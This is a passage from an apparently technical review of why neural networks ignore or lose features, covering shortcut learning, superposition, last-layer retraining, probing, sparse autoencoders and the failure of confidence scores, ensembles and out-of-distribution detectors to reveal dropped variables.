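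The examples where a shortcut fails are very important because they preserve some of the training signal for other features. Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 95% of cases, and a network relies on it alone with 95% confidence. The average signal left for a second feature that always predicts the label correctly is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, about a fifth of the initial 0.5. The signal stays at that level as long as the network uses only the cue, so starvation should delay learning of the second feature rather than prevent it. However, a large network can memorise the exceptions, which removes the signal without teaching the network the feature.

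To test their explanation, Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which stops the margins from growing large and so keeps the gradient from vanishing. On a set of celebrity photographs where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data, an ordinary network correctly identified the hair colour of 40.4% of blond men. With the penalty, that figure rose to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty had four settings, which they tuned separately for the two hair colours.

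Their result on coloured digits is harder to interpret. The penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on a test set where the link between colour and label was reversed. But in training, colour matched the label about 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so even an ideal classifier would have followed colour whenever the two disagreed. So besides restoring a starved feature, the penalty made the network rely on shape more than the training data justified. They also chose the penalty's strength using the test conditions, which helped it perform well there.

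Starvation can be helpful if the dominant feature remains reliable, because ignoring weaker features can keep a network from fitting noise. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but once a network can do so, training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

### Description length

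In the shortest-description account of Marty and colleagues, a harder feature has to repay the extra bits in its rule. If it adds ΔL bits and saves ΔD bits per example, it pays for itself after

N = ΔL / ΔD examples

A feature that costs 2,000 more bits and saves 0.2 bits per example pays after 2,000/0.2 = 10,000 examples.

The same arithmetic explains why more data can first help and later hurt. Suppose a shortcut takes 500 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while the core feature takes 2,500 bits and leaves 0.3. A third rule, which also exploits quirks of the places the data came from, takes 12,500 bits and leaves 0.2. The core feature gives a smaller total than the shortcut after 10,000 examples, and the third rule gives the smallest total after 100,000.

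| Training examples | Shortcut | Core feature | Core feature and local quirks | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,000 bits | 4,000 bits | 13,500 bits | Shortcut |
| 50,000 | 25,500 bits | 17,500 bits | 22,500 bits | Core feature |
| 200,000 | 100,500 bits | 62,500 bits | 52,500 bits | Local quirks |

A learner trained on 50,000 examples uses the feature that will still work elsewhere, but 200,000 examples are enough to justify learning local quirks, which will make it do worse in a new place.

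Marty and colleagues produced both changes with coloured digits, where the task was to say whether a digit was 5 or more. In the first set-up, colour indicated the right answer 75% of the time and shape always did. Networks relied on colour when data were scarce, but with plenty of data they relied on shape. In the second set-up, shape indicated the right answer 85% of the time, and the meaning of the colours depended on which of two sources a picture came from. A strip of pixels at the edge identified the source, but each source used 50 different strips, so a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use them. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, the networks switched to the strips, which would be useless for pictures from a third source.

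They measured how hard each feature is to learn. For each one, they shuffled all the other features, trained networks on growing amounts of data, and added up the loss in excess of its final level. The total is low for a feature that a network learns from only a few examples. They used these totals to predict the dataset size at which a network given all the features would switch, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed switches. This is impressive because the measurements involved no competition between features. But the method only works for features that someone has already thought of and can shuffle, and the tests used small networks with two hidden layers. The theory also assumes that a rule uses one set of features or another, whereas the real networks blended them near the switch.

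### Features ignored for lack of capacity

So far, the ignored feature was one that the network could have done without. A network can also drop a feature that it needs because it has nowhere to put it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a network that compresses n features into a smaller number m of internal numbers and then tries to recover them all:

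x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W gives each feature a direction in the internal space, and b holds an adjustable constant for each feature. The loss is the squared error in each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. The trained network may give a feature its own dimension, make it share dimensions with other features (called superposition), or ignore it.

The smallest case has two features and one internal number. Each feature is absent (zero) most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network can either store one feature and drop the other, or store both, the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. The ReLU then removes the signal with the wrong sign, so sharing works perfectly unless both features are present, in which case they partly cancel.

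Let p be the probability that a feature is present, and let I₁ and I₂ be the importance of the two features. Sharing one dimension between them gives an average loss of (I₁ + I₂)p²/6. Ignoring the second feature and always guessing its average gives a loss of I₂(p/3 − p²/4). If the features are equally important, sharing is better when p is below 57%. If one is ten times as important as the other, sharing is better only when p is below 16%. Above that, the network should use the dimension for the more important feature and ignore the other.

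Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes for different values of importance and rarity. They found sharp boundaries between them, both in theory and in trained networks, so a small change in how common or important a feature is can make it disappear. With five features and two internal numbers, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. It kept four when each was absent 80% of the time, and all five when each was absent 90% of the time. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

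Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that features can vanish even when they are all alike. They used 10,000 equally common and equally important features, of which 50 were present on average. In narrow networks, some features got clear directions while the rest got almost none, so nothing about a feature itself could have predicted its fate. As the width m increased, more features appeared, until all had a direction. If E is the average number of features present, the width needed for this grows roughly as

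m* ∼ E ln(n/E)

This is because ignoring a feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, whereas the interference from representing it falls as the network gets wider. For these numbers, E ln(n/E) is 265, before multiplying by a constant of order 1. When some features are more common than others, the network ignores the rarest first and has to be wider to represent every feature.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a similar model to explain why larger language models have lower loss. If a network represents only the most common features, its loss depends on the total frequency of the features it ignores. If it represents all of them with some overlap, the loss comes from interference and falls in proportion to 1/m. They compared these predictions with four families of open language models and concluded that these models represent all the features with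 some overlap.

That would be good for rare features, but the evidence for it is limited. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, notes that the fitted exponent, 0.91 ± 0.04, is close to the predicted 1, but that the comparison treats tokens (words or pieces of words) as the features and examines only the model's output layer. The comparison therefore doesn't identify what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network. A language model also has a reason to represent every token, since it must be able to output any of them, but that reason doesn't apply to a rare fact or an unusual combination of symptoms.

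Related work suggests that growth is uneven across features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies neurons that respond alike in separately trained models. Larger models have more of these neurons, but they make up a smaller share of the total. In the paper's simplified model, the most important features get their own neurons, less important ones share neurons, and those beyond a certain rank are not represented.

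### Where the explanations disagree

| Mechanism | Feature most at risk | More training data | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Hard to extract, even if predictive | No general prediction | Depth makes it worse |
| Gradient starvation | Predicts cases that a stronger feature already gets right | Helps if it includes cases that the stronger feature gets wrong | No help, since the proof assumes unlimited width |
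| Description length | Saves too few bits to cover its cost | Helps, then may hurt | Helps only if it makes the feature easier to learn |
| Limited capacity | Rare or unimportant | No help | Width restores it |

Limited capacity can't explain why networks ignore the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR, because the same kinds of network classify CIFAR photographs well when there are no digits. Gradient starvation and description length can both explain it. The digits always predict the label correctly, so once a network uses them, almost no gradient remains for learning the photographs, and the photographs would save almost no bits in describing the labels. Both explanations imply that adding more pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, but adding pictures in which the digit doesn't match the label should.

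The two accounts differ when a feature is amplified. Multiplying an input by 64 barely changes the length of the shortest rule that uses it but strongly affects what a network learns. Marty and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it measures complexity by training networks, so its results reflect which features networks learn more readily.

Neither explanation easily accounts for one result. Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on clean pictures and continued training it on pictures with the added pixel. A network trained on clean pictures gets 99.5% of those altered pictures right, so there should have been little gradient left for learning the pixel and few bits to save. Yet the network still came to rely on the pixel. A possible cause is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step and could gradually replace a feature that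 needs many large weights with one that needs few. If so, a network that learns a good feature first won't necessarily keep it.

### What scale changes

Extra width should help when a network ignores a feature for lack of room. Extra data can't help in the toy models. Liu and colleagues drew new data at every training step, and narrow networks with strong weight decay still ignored most features. Lowering the weight decay at the same width took their model from representing only the most common features to representing nearly all of them. Width helps much less when an easier feature makes the harder one unnecessary. With the one-pixel shortcut, LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, scored 22.2% on clean pictures, while the far larger WideResNet-28-10 scored 12.8%.

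More data can make the core feature worth learning, but this helps only if training lasts long enough to learn it. Paren doubled the width of a transformer, doubled the number of training steps and increased the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000. The larger model did worse on parity features. Its training accuracy was also low in these cases, so the problem was slow learning rather than poor generalisation. Calculating from the batch size, the small model saw each example about 320 times and the large one about 21 times. Training for the same number of passes over the larger dataset reduced the slowdown but did not remove it.

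Şirin and colleagues tested several large pretrained models, including two made for tissue images, on the texture tasks and found that they can also rely too heavily on low-frequency components. The largest models reduced the problem but required a lot of computation, and they could still be much less accurate than a small network trained from scratch on images without those components.

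## Finding out whether a feature was lost or only left unused

A network that ignores a feature may have lost it from its representation, or may still represent it but give it too little weight. The outputs can look the same in both cases, but the repairs differ. An underweighted feature can be fixed in minutes by fitting new weights on the existing representation, while a lost feature requires retraining the representation, perhaps on different data.

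### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of most classifiers computes a score for each class from the representation h:

score = w·h + b

Ordinary training fits w and b to the same data as the rest of the network, so they favour any shortcut that works there. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced them with values fitted where the shortcut doesn't work. One of their datasets is Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. About 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures break the pattern. The test has four steps:

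1. Train the network as usual and measure its accuracy for each combination of bird and background. The lowest figure is the worst-group accuracy.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. From pictures outside the training set, take the whole of the smallest group and an equal number at random from each of the others. The background now gives no information about the bird.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set and measure the worst-group accuracy again.

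For Waterbirds, the balanced set has about 500 pictures and the representation has 2,048 numbers, so a new layer could easily overfit. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and average the weights learned from ten randomly drawn balanced sets.

If the new last layer raises accuracy to about the level of a network trained without the shortcut, the feature was present and the new layer fixes the problem. A partial rise suggests that the network learned the feature poorly or mixed it with the shortcut, so changing some earlier layers may help. If accuracy barely changes, the feature may be gone. In the extreme case, called feature collapse, inputs that differ only in that feature get the same representation, so no new last layer can help.

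A failed test is weak evidence that a feature was lost unless the retraining set is balanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of both the training and retraining sets in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining generally beat ordinary training only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set. Retraining on a random sample of the original data could therefore show no gain even if the representation held the core feature perfectly.

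### Evidence that core features are usually present

Kirichenko and colleagues applied the method to two image tasks and two text tasks:

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA: hair colour | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
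| CivilComments: toxic comments | Mentions of gender, race or religion | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works, so they fall when the network relies less on the shortcut. The balanced pictures alone can't have taught the network to recognise birds, because when Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds set, the worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

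They also removed all 240 exceptions from the training data. The resulting network got 38.4% of the worst group right on normal test pictures, but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds got 95.5%. The score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a strong background score could outweigh a correct score for the bird. They concluded that networks often learn core features well even when they rely on shortcuts. Hill and colleagues' results fit this view, because retrained networks performed much like networks trained throughout on data with the same balance, especially on CivilComments.

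But all the networks in the table had already been trained on large general collections of images or text, which could have supplied the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this for the image tasks. On Waterbirds, a network trained only on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy with a new last layer. Training on Waterbirds itself added only about four points. For a network trained on Waterbirds from scratch, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. CelebA, which has many more pictures, gives better evidence that a network can learn the core features from the task's own data. Retraining the last layer of a network trained on CelebA from scratch raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, while ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%.

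They also returned to the joined pictures of Shah and colleagues, with the digit as the shortcut and the other half as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could classify the other half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer could still classify pictures of clothing well, but a network trained only on digits did about as well in the same test, reaching 92.1%. On photographs of cars and trucks, the digits-only network reached 61.4%, which was also comparable. So when the shortcut was perfect, successful decoding was no evidence that the network had learned anything about the clothing or the photographs from training. This agrees with gradient starvation, in which a few exceptions to the shortcut preserve some of the training signal.

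### When training loses the core feature

In Waterbirds, the label always matches the bird and the background is misleading 5% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that retraining depends on this advantage. They analyse a linear network in which the core feature predicts the outcome with error variance σ_c² and the shortcut with error variance σ_s². The best fit to the training data gives the core feature the weight

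α = σ_s² / (σ_c² + σ_s²)

and the shortcut the remaining 1 − α. Suppose the network has merged both into a single internal number, and the shortcut later becomes pure noise. A new last layer can only rescale that number. Bringing the core feature's weight back to 1 multiplies everything by 1/α, so the shortcut's weight becomes (1 − α)/α = σ_c²/σ_s². The expected squared error is then

σ_c² (1 + σ_c²/σ_s²)

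The smallest possible error is σ_c². If the core feature has a quarter of the shortcut's error variance, the error after retraining is 25% above this minimum. If it has four times the shortcut's variance, the error is five times the minimum, unless the new layer leaves part of the core signal unused. Ye and colleagues prove that the same expression limits the error of wider networks after long training when the core feature is less noisy than the shortcut.

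They tested this on Waterbirds by flipping up to 10% of the labels while keeping the background's error rate at 5%. They grouped pictures by background only, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Worst-group accuracy after retraining fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. With features taken straight from an ImageNet network, it stayed at about 93%, although the new last layer was fitted to equally noisy labels. Training on Waterbirds had therefore damaged a representation that was adequate at the start.

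The proposed remedy is to freeze a compressed version of the original features as a quarter of the representation and train only the rest. With 10% of labels flipped, this scored 92.4%. The frozen features alone scored slightly higher (93.1%), so the benefit came from protecting the old features.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, examine how the complexity of the features affects learning. In one experiment, the core feature is the parity of 10 bits and the shortcut is the parity of 4 other bits, which agrees with the label in a share λ of cases. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the training signal for the core feature is multiplied by

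4λ(1 − λ)

When λ is 95%, the signal falls to about a fifth, the same drop as in gradient starvation. When λ is 99%, it falls to about 4%. Simpler shortcuts do more harm because the network learns them sooner, which shrinks the signal earlier. With unlimited data, the networks still learned the core feature completely at 99% agreement, so a core feature that seems lost may need only longer training. With limited data, slower learning led to worse results. The theory also suggests that a small network may never learn the core feature because the shortcut takes up its neurons.

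Qiu and colleagues also found that the networks used largely separate neurons for the two features, so a new last layer could turn down the shortcut's neurons and leave the others alone. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, found more mixing in image networks. They used digits joined to photographs, replaced one half at a time, and measured how much the output changed:

core share = change from replacing the photograph / sum of the changes from replacing each half

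The core share was 69.9% after ordinary training, 81.6% with a new last layer, and 95.6% in a network trained with uninformative digits. Average pooling, a standard step, limited the share that a new last layer could reach. Before pooling, each internal feature has a grid of values for different parts of the picture, and most values respond to either the digit or the photograph. Pooling averages the grid into one number that responds to both.

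Chew and Wang replaced the average with an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each position, and trained it with the last layer on balanced data. The core share rose to 95.2%. Retraining the last convolutional layer instead of adding attention involved more parameters but reached only 85.7%. Information about the photograph was therefore present, but in a form that a new last layer couldn't fully separate. Accuracy on pictures that break the pattern rose less than the core share, from 67.5% after ordinary training to 75.6% with a new last layer and 79.0% with attention. Attention had no advantage when the shortcut was colour that covered the digit.

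The two findings about neurons may be compatible. For image networks, Qiu and colleagues looked at which neurons got large weights when they fitted the last layer to each feature, while Chew and Wang measured what each neuron responded to. A neuron can respond to both features but get a large weight for only one.

Underweighting is a reasonable first guess for a large pretrained network if the training data include some exceptions to the shortcut and the labels follow the core feature closely. I would not make that guess for a small network trained from scratch, or for a shortcut with no exceptions.

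Testing whether a feature was lost or only left unused requires examples where the shortcut fails, which are harder to find when nobody has labelled the shortcut. Some methods infer them from the mistakes of a briefly trained model. Qiu and colleagues found that this can fail when the shortcut is not much simpler than the core feature, because the network learns both at once. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) instead look among pictures with class scores near zero, where the network is unsure.

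### What a probe can show

A last layer fitted to balanced data is a linear probe for the label, and probes for other variables raise the same questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can read it. Suppose a representation stores two random bits as separate numbers, and we want to predict whether the bits differ. A logistic regression can do no better than predict a probability of 50% every time, even though the two numbers determine the answer.

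A probe with a hidden layer could get every case right, but it could do the same with the raw bits because it can compare them itself. Its success would therefore not show that the network had compared them. A linear probe can fail even when the information is present.

Random labels help measure how much a probe can learn by itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe on text can score well by memorising individual words. A control for this assigns each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, memorisation could explain most of its success. The number of examples a probe needs is also informative, since a variable encoded explicitly in the representation should take few to learn.

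Another control is to run the probe on an untrained network of the same design, which measures how much the probe can read when the network has learned nothing. A network trained only on the shortcut is a stricter baseline, as the 92.1% result for clothing shows.

Neither baseline shows whether the output depends on the variable. To test that, we can remove the direction that the probe reads. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, we replace each representation h with

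h′ = h − (h·v) v

and run the rest of the network. If the output changes no more than it does after removing a random direction, the network probably wasn't relying on v. We should also train a new probe on h′, because another direction may hold the same information. Elazar and colleagues used this kind of test in 2021. As *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts, they found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on what it reads.

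Later experiments found the same mismatch in several kinds of model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode the broader category a concept belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, a linear readout often recovered the category reasonably well, but changing the representation along the decoded directions only weakly affected the model's word predictions. Two smaller Llama models scored relatively well on both tests. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text. A probe on the full representation succeeded at every layer, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5, so the probe's accuracy did not show where to intervene.

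A weak probe result also doesn't rule out that a feature influences the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and keep a separate representation for each patch of the picture. In the middle layers, swapping in representations from another picture changed the answer even though probes could read little of the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the patches containing objects, but the same kind of swap no longer affected the answer.

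### Matching directions that never activate

Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels. They rebuild a representation by adding a few directions, called atoms, from a large learned set. An encoder determines which atoms are active for each input. Researchers often count a known feature as recovered if some atom points in nearly the same direction as the feature.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether those atoms respond to the features they match. Bal used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which was trained to compress 32 features into 8 numbers. It kept 22 features and dropped 10. Bal trained one good autoencoder and one deliberately poor one. An atom matched a feature if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means they lie along the same line. Bal then presented each feature by itself 500 times.

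The good autoencoder had matches for all 22 features, but two of the matching atoms never became active for their feature, even though their cosine similarities were above 0.999. The poor autoencoder matched 18 features, and three of the matching atoms never became active. Removing an inactive atom changes nothing, so Bal calls such matches causally inert. The abstract's much higher figure of up to 77% counts 17 of 22 closest matches in an earlier run, most of which were below the 0.90 threshold.

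Each of the two inert matches in the good autoencoder came from a pair of features that the toy model stored along one line with opposite signs. The autoencoder learned one atom for each pair, and its encoder activates atoms only for positive values. Matching ignores sign, so both features count as recovered even though the atom responds to only one of them.

Someone monitoring that atom would miss the other feature completely. But forcing the atom to a negative value strongly changed that feature's output, so the atom could still be used to control it. The toy model represents the feature well, so an inert atom is a fault in the readout and does not show that the model ignores the feature. Bal also checked 83 concepts in a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model. Seven had a matching atom, and one of those atoms never became active. Seven atoms are too few to estimate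 how common the problem is in real models.

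## Why confidence scores do not reveal the omission

A model generally doesn't become less confident when a variable it dropped begins to matter, because it computes its confidence from the variables it kept. Confidence scores therefore can't generally replace balanced data, probes and interventions, even though those methods all take effort.

### Inputs that share a representation

Suppose two inputs, x and x′, differ only in a dropped variable u, so that a network f turns both into the same representation z. Then for any score s computed from z,

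s(f(x)) = s(z) = s(f(x′))

Any confidence score computed from z is the same for both inputs, because z is the same for both. This is true whether the score is the probability of the most likely class, the distance from z to the nearest training case, or the output of a second network trained to predict errors.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, apply this argument to detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Some detectors use a classifier's last-layer features, and others use its class scores, which are computed from those features. Both kinds therefore fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features. In one demonstration, they trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to tell cats from dogs. They then used a standard distance between features to pick out pictures of dogs, and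 the detector's AUC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Even across many cases, confidence scores don't reveal the omission if the kept variables are distributed as before. In the worked example with a cue and a cause, confidence stays at 95% while accuracy falls to 50%.

Scores can respond when the kept variables also change. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues measure surprise as the difference between the latent state a world model predicts and the one it then infers from its sensors. In simulated driving and robot tasks, surprise grew as they added more noise to the sensors. Their agent used it to decide which sensors to ignore, and outperformed the alternatives when sensors failed. But the noise reached the latent state, and at least one sensor always remained unaffected. A change in the omitted variable u raises surprise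 only if something the model kept changes as well.

### Calibration on held-out data

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The usual check uses held-out data, cases set aside from the same source as the training data. If c(z) is the confidence that a calibrated predictor states, then

c(z) = Σᵤ P(correct | z,u) p(u|z)

The weights p(u|z) come from the held-out data, where they are the same as in training. In the worked example, the cue agrees with the cause in 95% of held-out cases, so the predictor passes the check perfectly. Recalibrating a model on such data only makes its estimate of the same average more accurate.

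The average also hides the results for each value of u. The predictor is right exactly when the cue agrees with the cause, but its confidence is 95% in every case. Recalibrating on labelled cases from the new conditions would correct its confidence to 50% without improving its accuracy, but someone would first need a reason to collect those cases.

### Ensembles that agree in error

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points and see where they disagree. This can work when the networks rely on different features, but if they all rely on the same cue, they give the same answer even when it is wrong.

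In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues found that when the data had several equally simple features, different networks used different ones, and combining the networks helped. When one feature was simpler but less reliable than the others, every network used it. The networks misclassified the same cases, so the ensemble was no better than its members. According to *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), changing the architecture, training settings or random seed does not affect this preference for simpler features. The paper proposes training a collection of models to differ from each other, which uncovers predictive patterns that ordinary training ignores. If one model uses the cue and another uses the cause, they will disagree when the cue and the cause lead to different predictions.

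Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, found a case where shortcuts made ordinary ensembles disagree more. They trained sets of three networks to sort pictures of the digits 1 to 9 into three groups, each with its own colour, and tested them on uncoloured zeros. When at least 95% of the training pictures had their group's colour, the networks mostly gave conflicting answers, each with nearly full confidence. Without the shortcut, disagreement varied widely from picture to picture. But the test pictures had no colour, so the variable the networks relied on had an unusual value. In the worked example, the cue always has a familiar value, so it gives no cause for disagreement between networks that have learned it. Wimmer and colleagues also acknowledge that all the networks in an ensemble may learn the same shortcut.

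Separately developed language models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

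Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If one model is wrong on 10% of false claims and another on 5%, both would be wrong on 0.5% of them if their errors were independent, and on 5% at most. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.26 between one kind of probe on models from different families. If the two models' errors had that correlation, both would be wrong on 2.2% of false claims, more than four times the rate for independent models.

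Adding more models soon stops helping. If n equally good estimates have errors with correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1) r]

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they made rough numerical estimates, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65. For three models forecasting events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77, which makes them worth about 1.2. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. These correlations don't show that the models dropped the same variable. Similar training text, ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key can all produce shared errors, although removing suspected mistakes in the key made little difference to the numerical estimates.

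### Feature collapse in deep kernel learning

Researchers encountered the problem of shared representations when they tried to make neural networks account for distance from the training data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input moves away from that data. Distances between raw images mean little, so deep kernel learning first passes each image through a network and then applies the Gaussian process to the resulting features. The Gaussian process should be uncertain about an image unlike any in training, but this works only if the network places that image's features away from the training features.

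van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, explained why the network often doesn't. The training objective has one term for fitting the data and another that penalises complexity. Once training has converged, the first is constant, so further improvement has to come from the second:

log |K + σ²I|

Here K is a table of similarities between the features of every pair of training cases, σ² is the noise variance, and the bars denote a determinant. For two cases with similarity k and very little noise, the determinant is about 1 − k². This approaches zero as k approaches 1, so the objective improves when the network moves features together. Nothing in the objective keeps the features of unfamiliar images away from where the training features gather.

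Researchers trained two versions of deep kernel learning on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and tested whether the models' uncertainty could be used to pick out pictures of house numbers. One version classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.498, no better than guessing. The other version's AUROC was 0.876.

### Domain feature collapse

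Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, claim that this kind of loss is inevitable when all the training data come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite images. They split the input into class features x_y, which determine the label, and domain features x_d, which identify the kind of image. Their theorem considers a representation that is sufficient for the label and minimises the information bottleneck objective, I(x;z) − β I(z;y). For such a representation,

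I(x_d;z) = 0

Within a single domain, x_d carries no information about the label, so each bit about x_d that z encodes increases the first term without improving the second. For example, knowing that the input is an X-ray does not help a classifier identify lung diseases when every input is one.

The theorem makes two strong assumptions. It assumes that domain features and class features are independent, which would be false if, for example, one disease were mostly photographed with a particular scanner. It also assumes full compression, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge real networks may not achieve. They use Fano's inequality, a standard bound on error rates, to argue that even then, the domain can't be identified reliably from a representation that contains little information about it.

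A further gap is that mutual information depends on the distribution, and the training distribution used here contains only one domain. A network whose representation is independent of x_d among X-rays could still respond strongly to a photograph of a street. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

The experiments use FPR@95 to measure how much the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. The detector's threshold is set so that 95% of one group falls on the correct side, and FPR@95 is the share of the other group that falls on the wrong side. Papers differ on which group they use to set the threshold. FPR@95 is 0% for a perfect detector and 95% for a score that carries no information.

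For a network trained to classify images of colon tissue, using the top class probability as the score gave an average FPR@95 of 53.0% on eight sets of images from other domains. The score detected chest X-rays well (3.3%) but detected textures no better than chance (96.1%). The paper's abstract gives the 53% figure for handwritten digits, but its detailed results list 38.2% for digits.

Better evidence for the theory comes from comparing one network, DINOv2, before and after training on the narrow task. DINOv2 is an image network that Meta trained on a very broad collection of unlabeled images. The table gives average FPR@95 over ten datasets. "New classes" are classes from the same domain that were left out of training, such as forests for a network trained only on other kinds of satellite image.

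| Network and score | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, distance to training pictures | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, top class probability | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, distance to training pictures | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Both networks, distance to training pictures | 65.2% | 3.2% |

The first and third rows use the same kind of score, so the rise from 0.9% to 25.4% comes from the training. Fine-tuning made the network somewhat better at detecting new classes and much worse at detecting other domains.

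However, "collapse" overstates what happened. Switching from class probability to distance between features cut the average from 53.0% to 13.2% with the colon network unchanged, so the features must have kept a good deal of information about the domain. Yang and colleagues accept that poor detection doesn't prove the information is absent, since a score may fail to use it.

### A lost variable that sets the noise

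Confidence can also be wrong on familiar data. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, consider predictions of a number whose noise varies from case to case. Their example is

y = a x₁ + b x₂² ε

where ε is standard random noise. The average of y depends only on x₁, and its spread depends only on x₂. A network trained to predict the average has no reason to keep x₂. Anyone who later fits a second output to estimate the spread from the network's last layer will then get the same answer for every x₂.

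Suppose b is 1 and x₂ is equally often 1 or 3. The true standard deviation is then 1 in half the cases and 9 in the other half. Without x₂, the best single estimate is √[(1 + 81)/2] ≈ 6.4, which is far too high for the first half and too low for the second.

A network's earlier layers may still hold information that its last layer has lost. Jordahn and colleagues therefore leave the trained network unchanged, fit a simple variance estimate to each layer, and combine the estimates. They use held-out data for the fitting because a large network can match its training cases so closely that the remaining errors suggest almost no noise. On molecules, faces and tables of records, intermediate layers generally gave better estimates than the last layer. The combined estimate usually matched or beat networks trained to predict the average and the variance together. For one molecular property, it did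 so with only 200 held-out cases.

The last layer had not always lost the information, though. On the molecular data, a small nonlinear network given only the last layer could do about as well as the best intermediate layer, if its settings were well chosen. There the simple estimate failed because the information was in a form it couldn't use. The method takes little compute, but it can't recover a variable that no layer holds, and held-out data from the old conditions can't show how the noise will change in new ones.

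### Preserving distances

If collapse is the problem, one remedy is to forbid it. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write the constraint as

K_L d(x,x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K_U d(x,x′)

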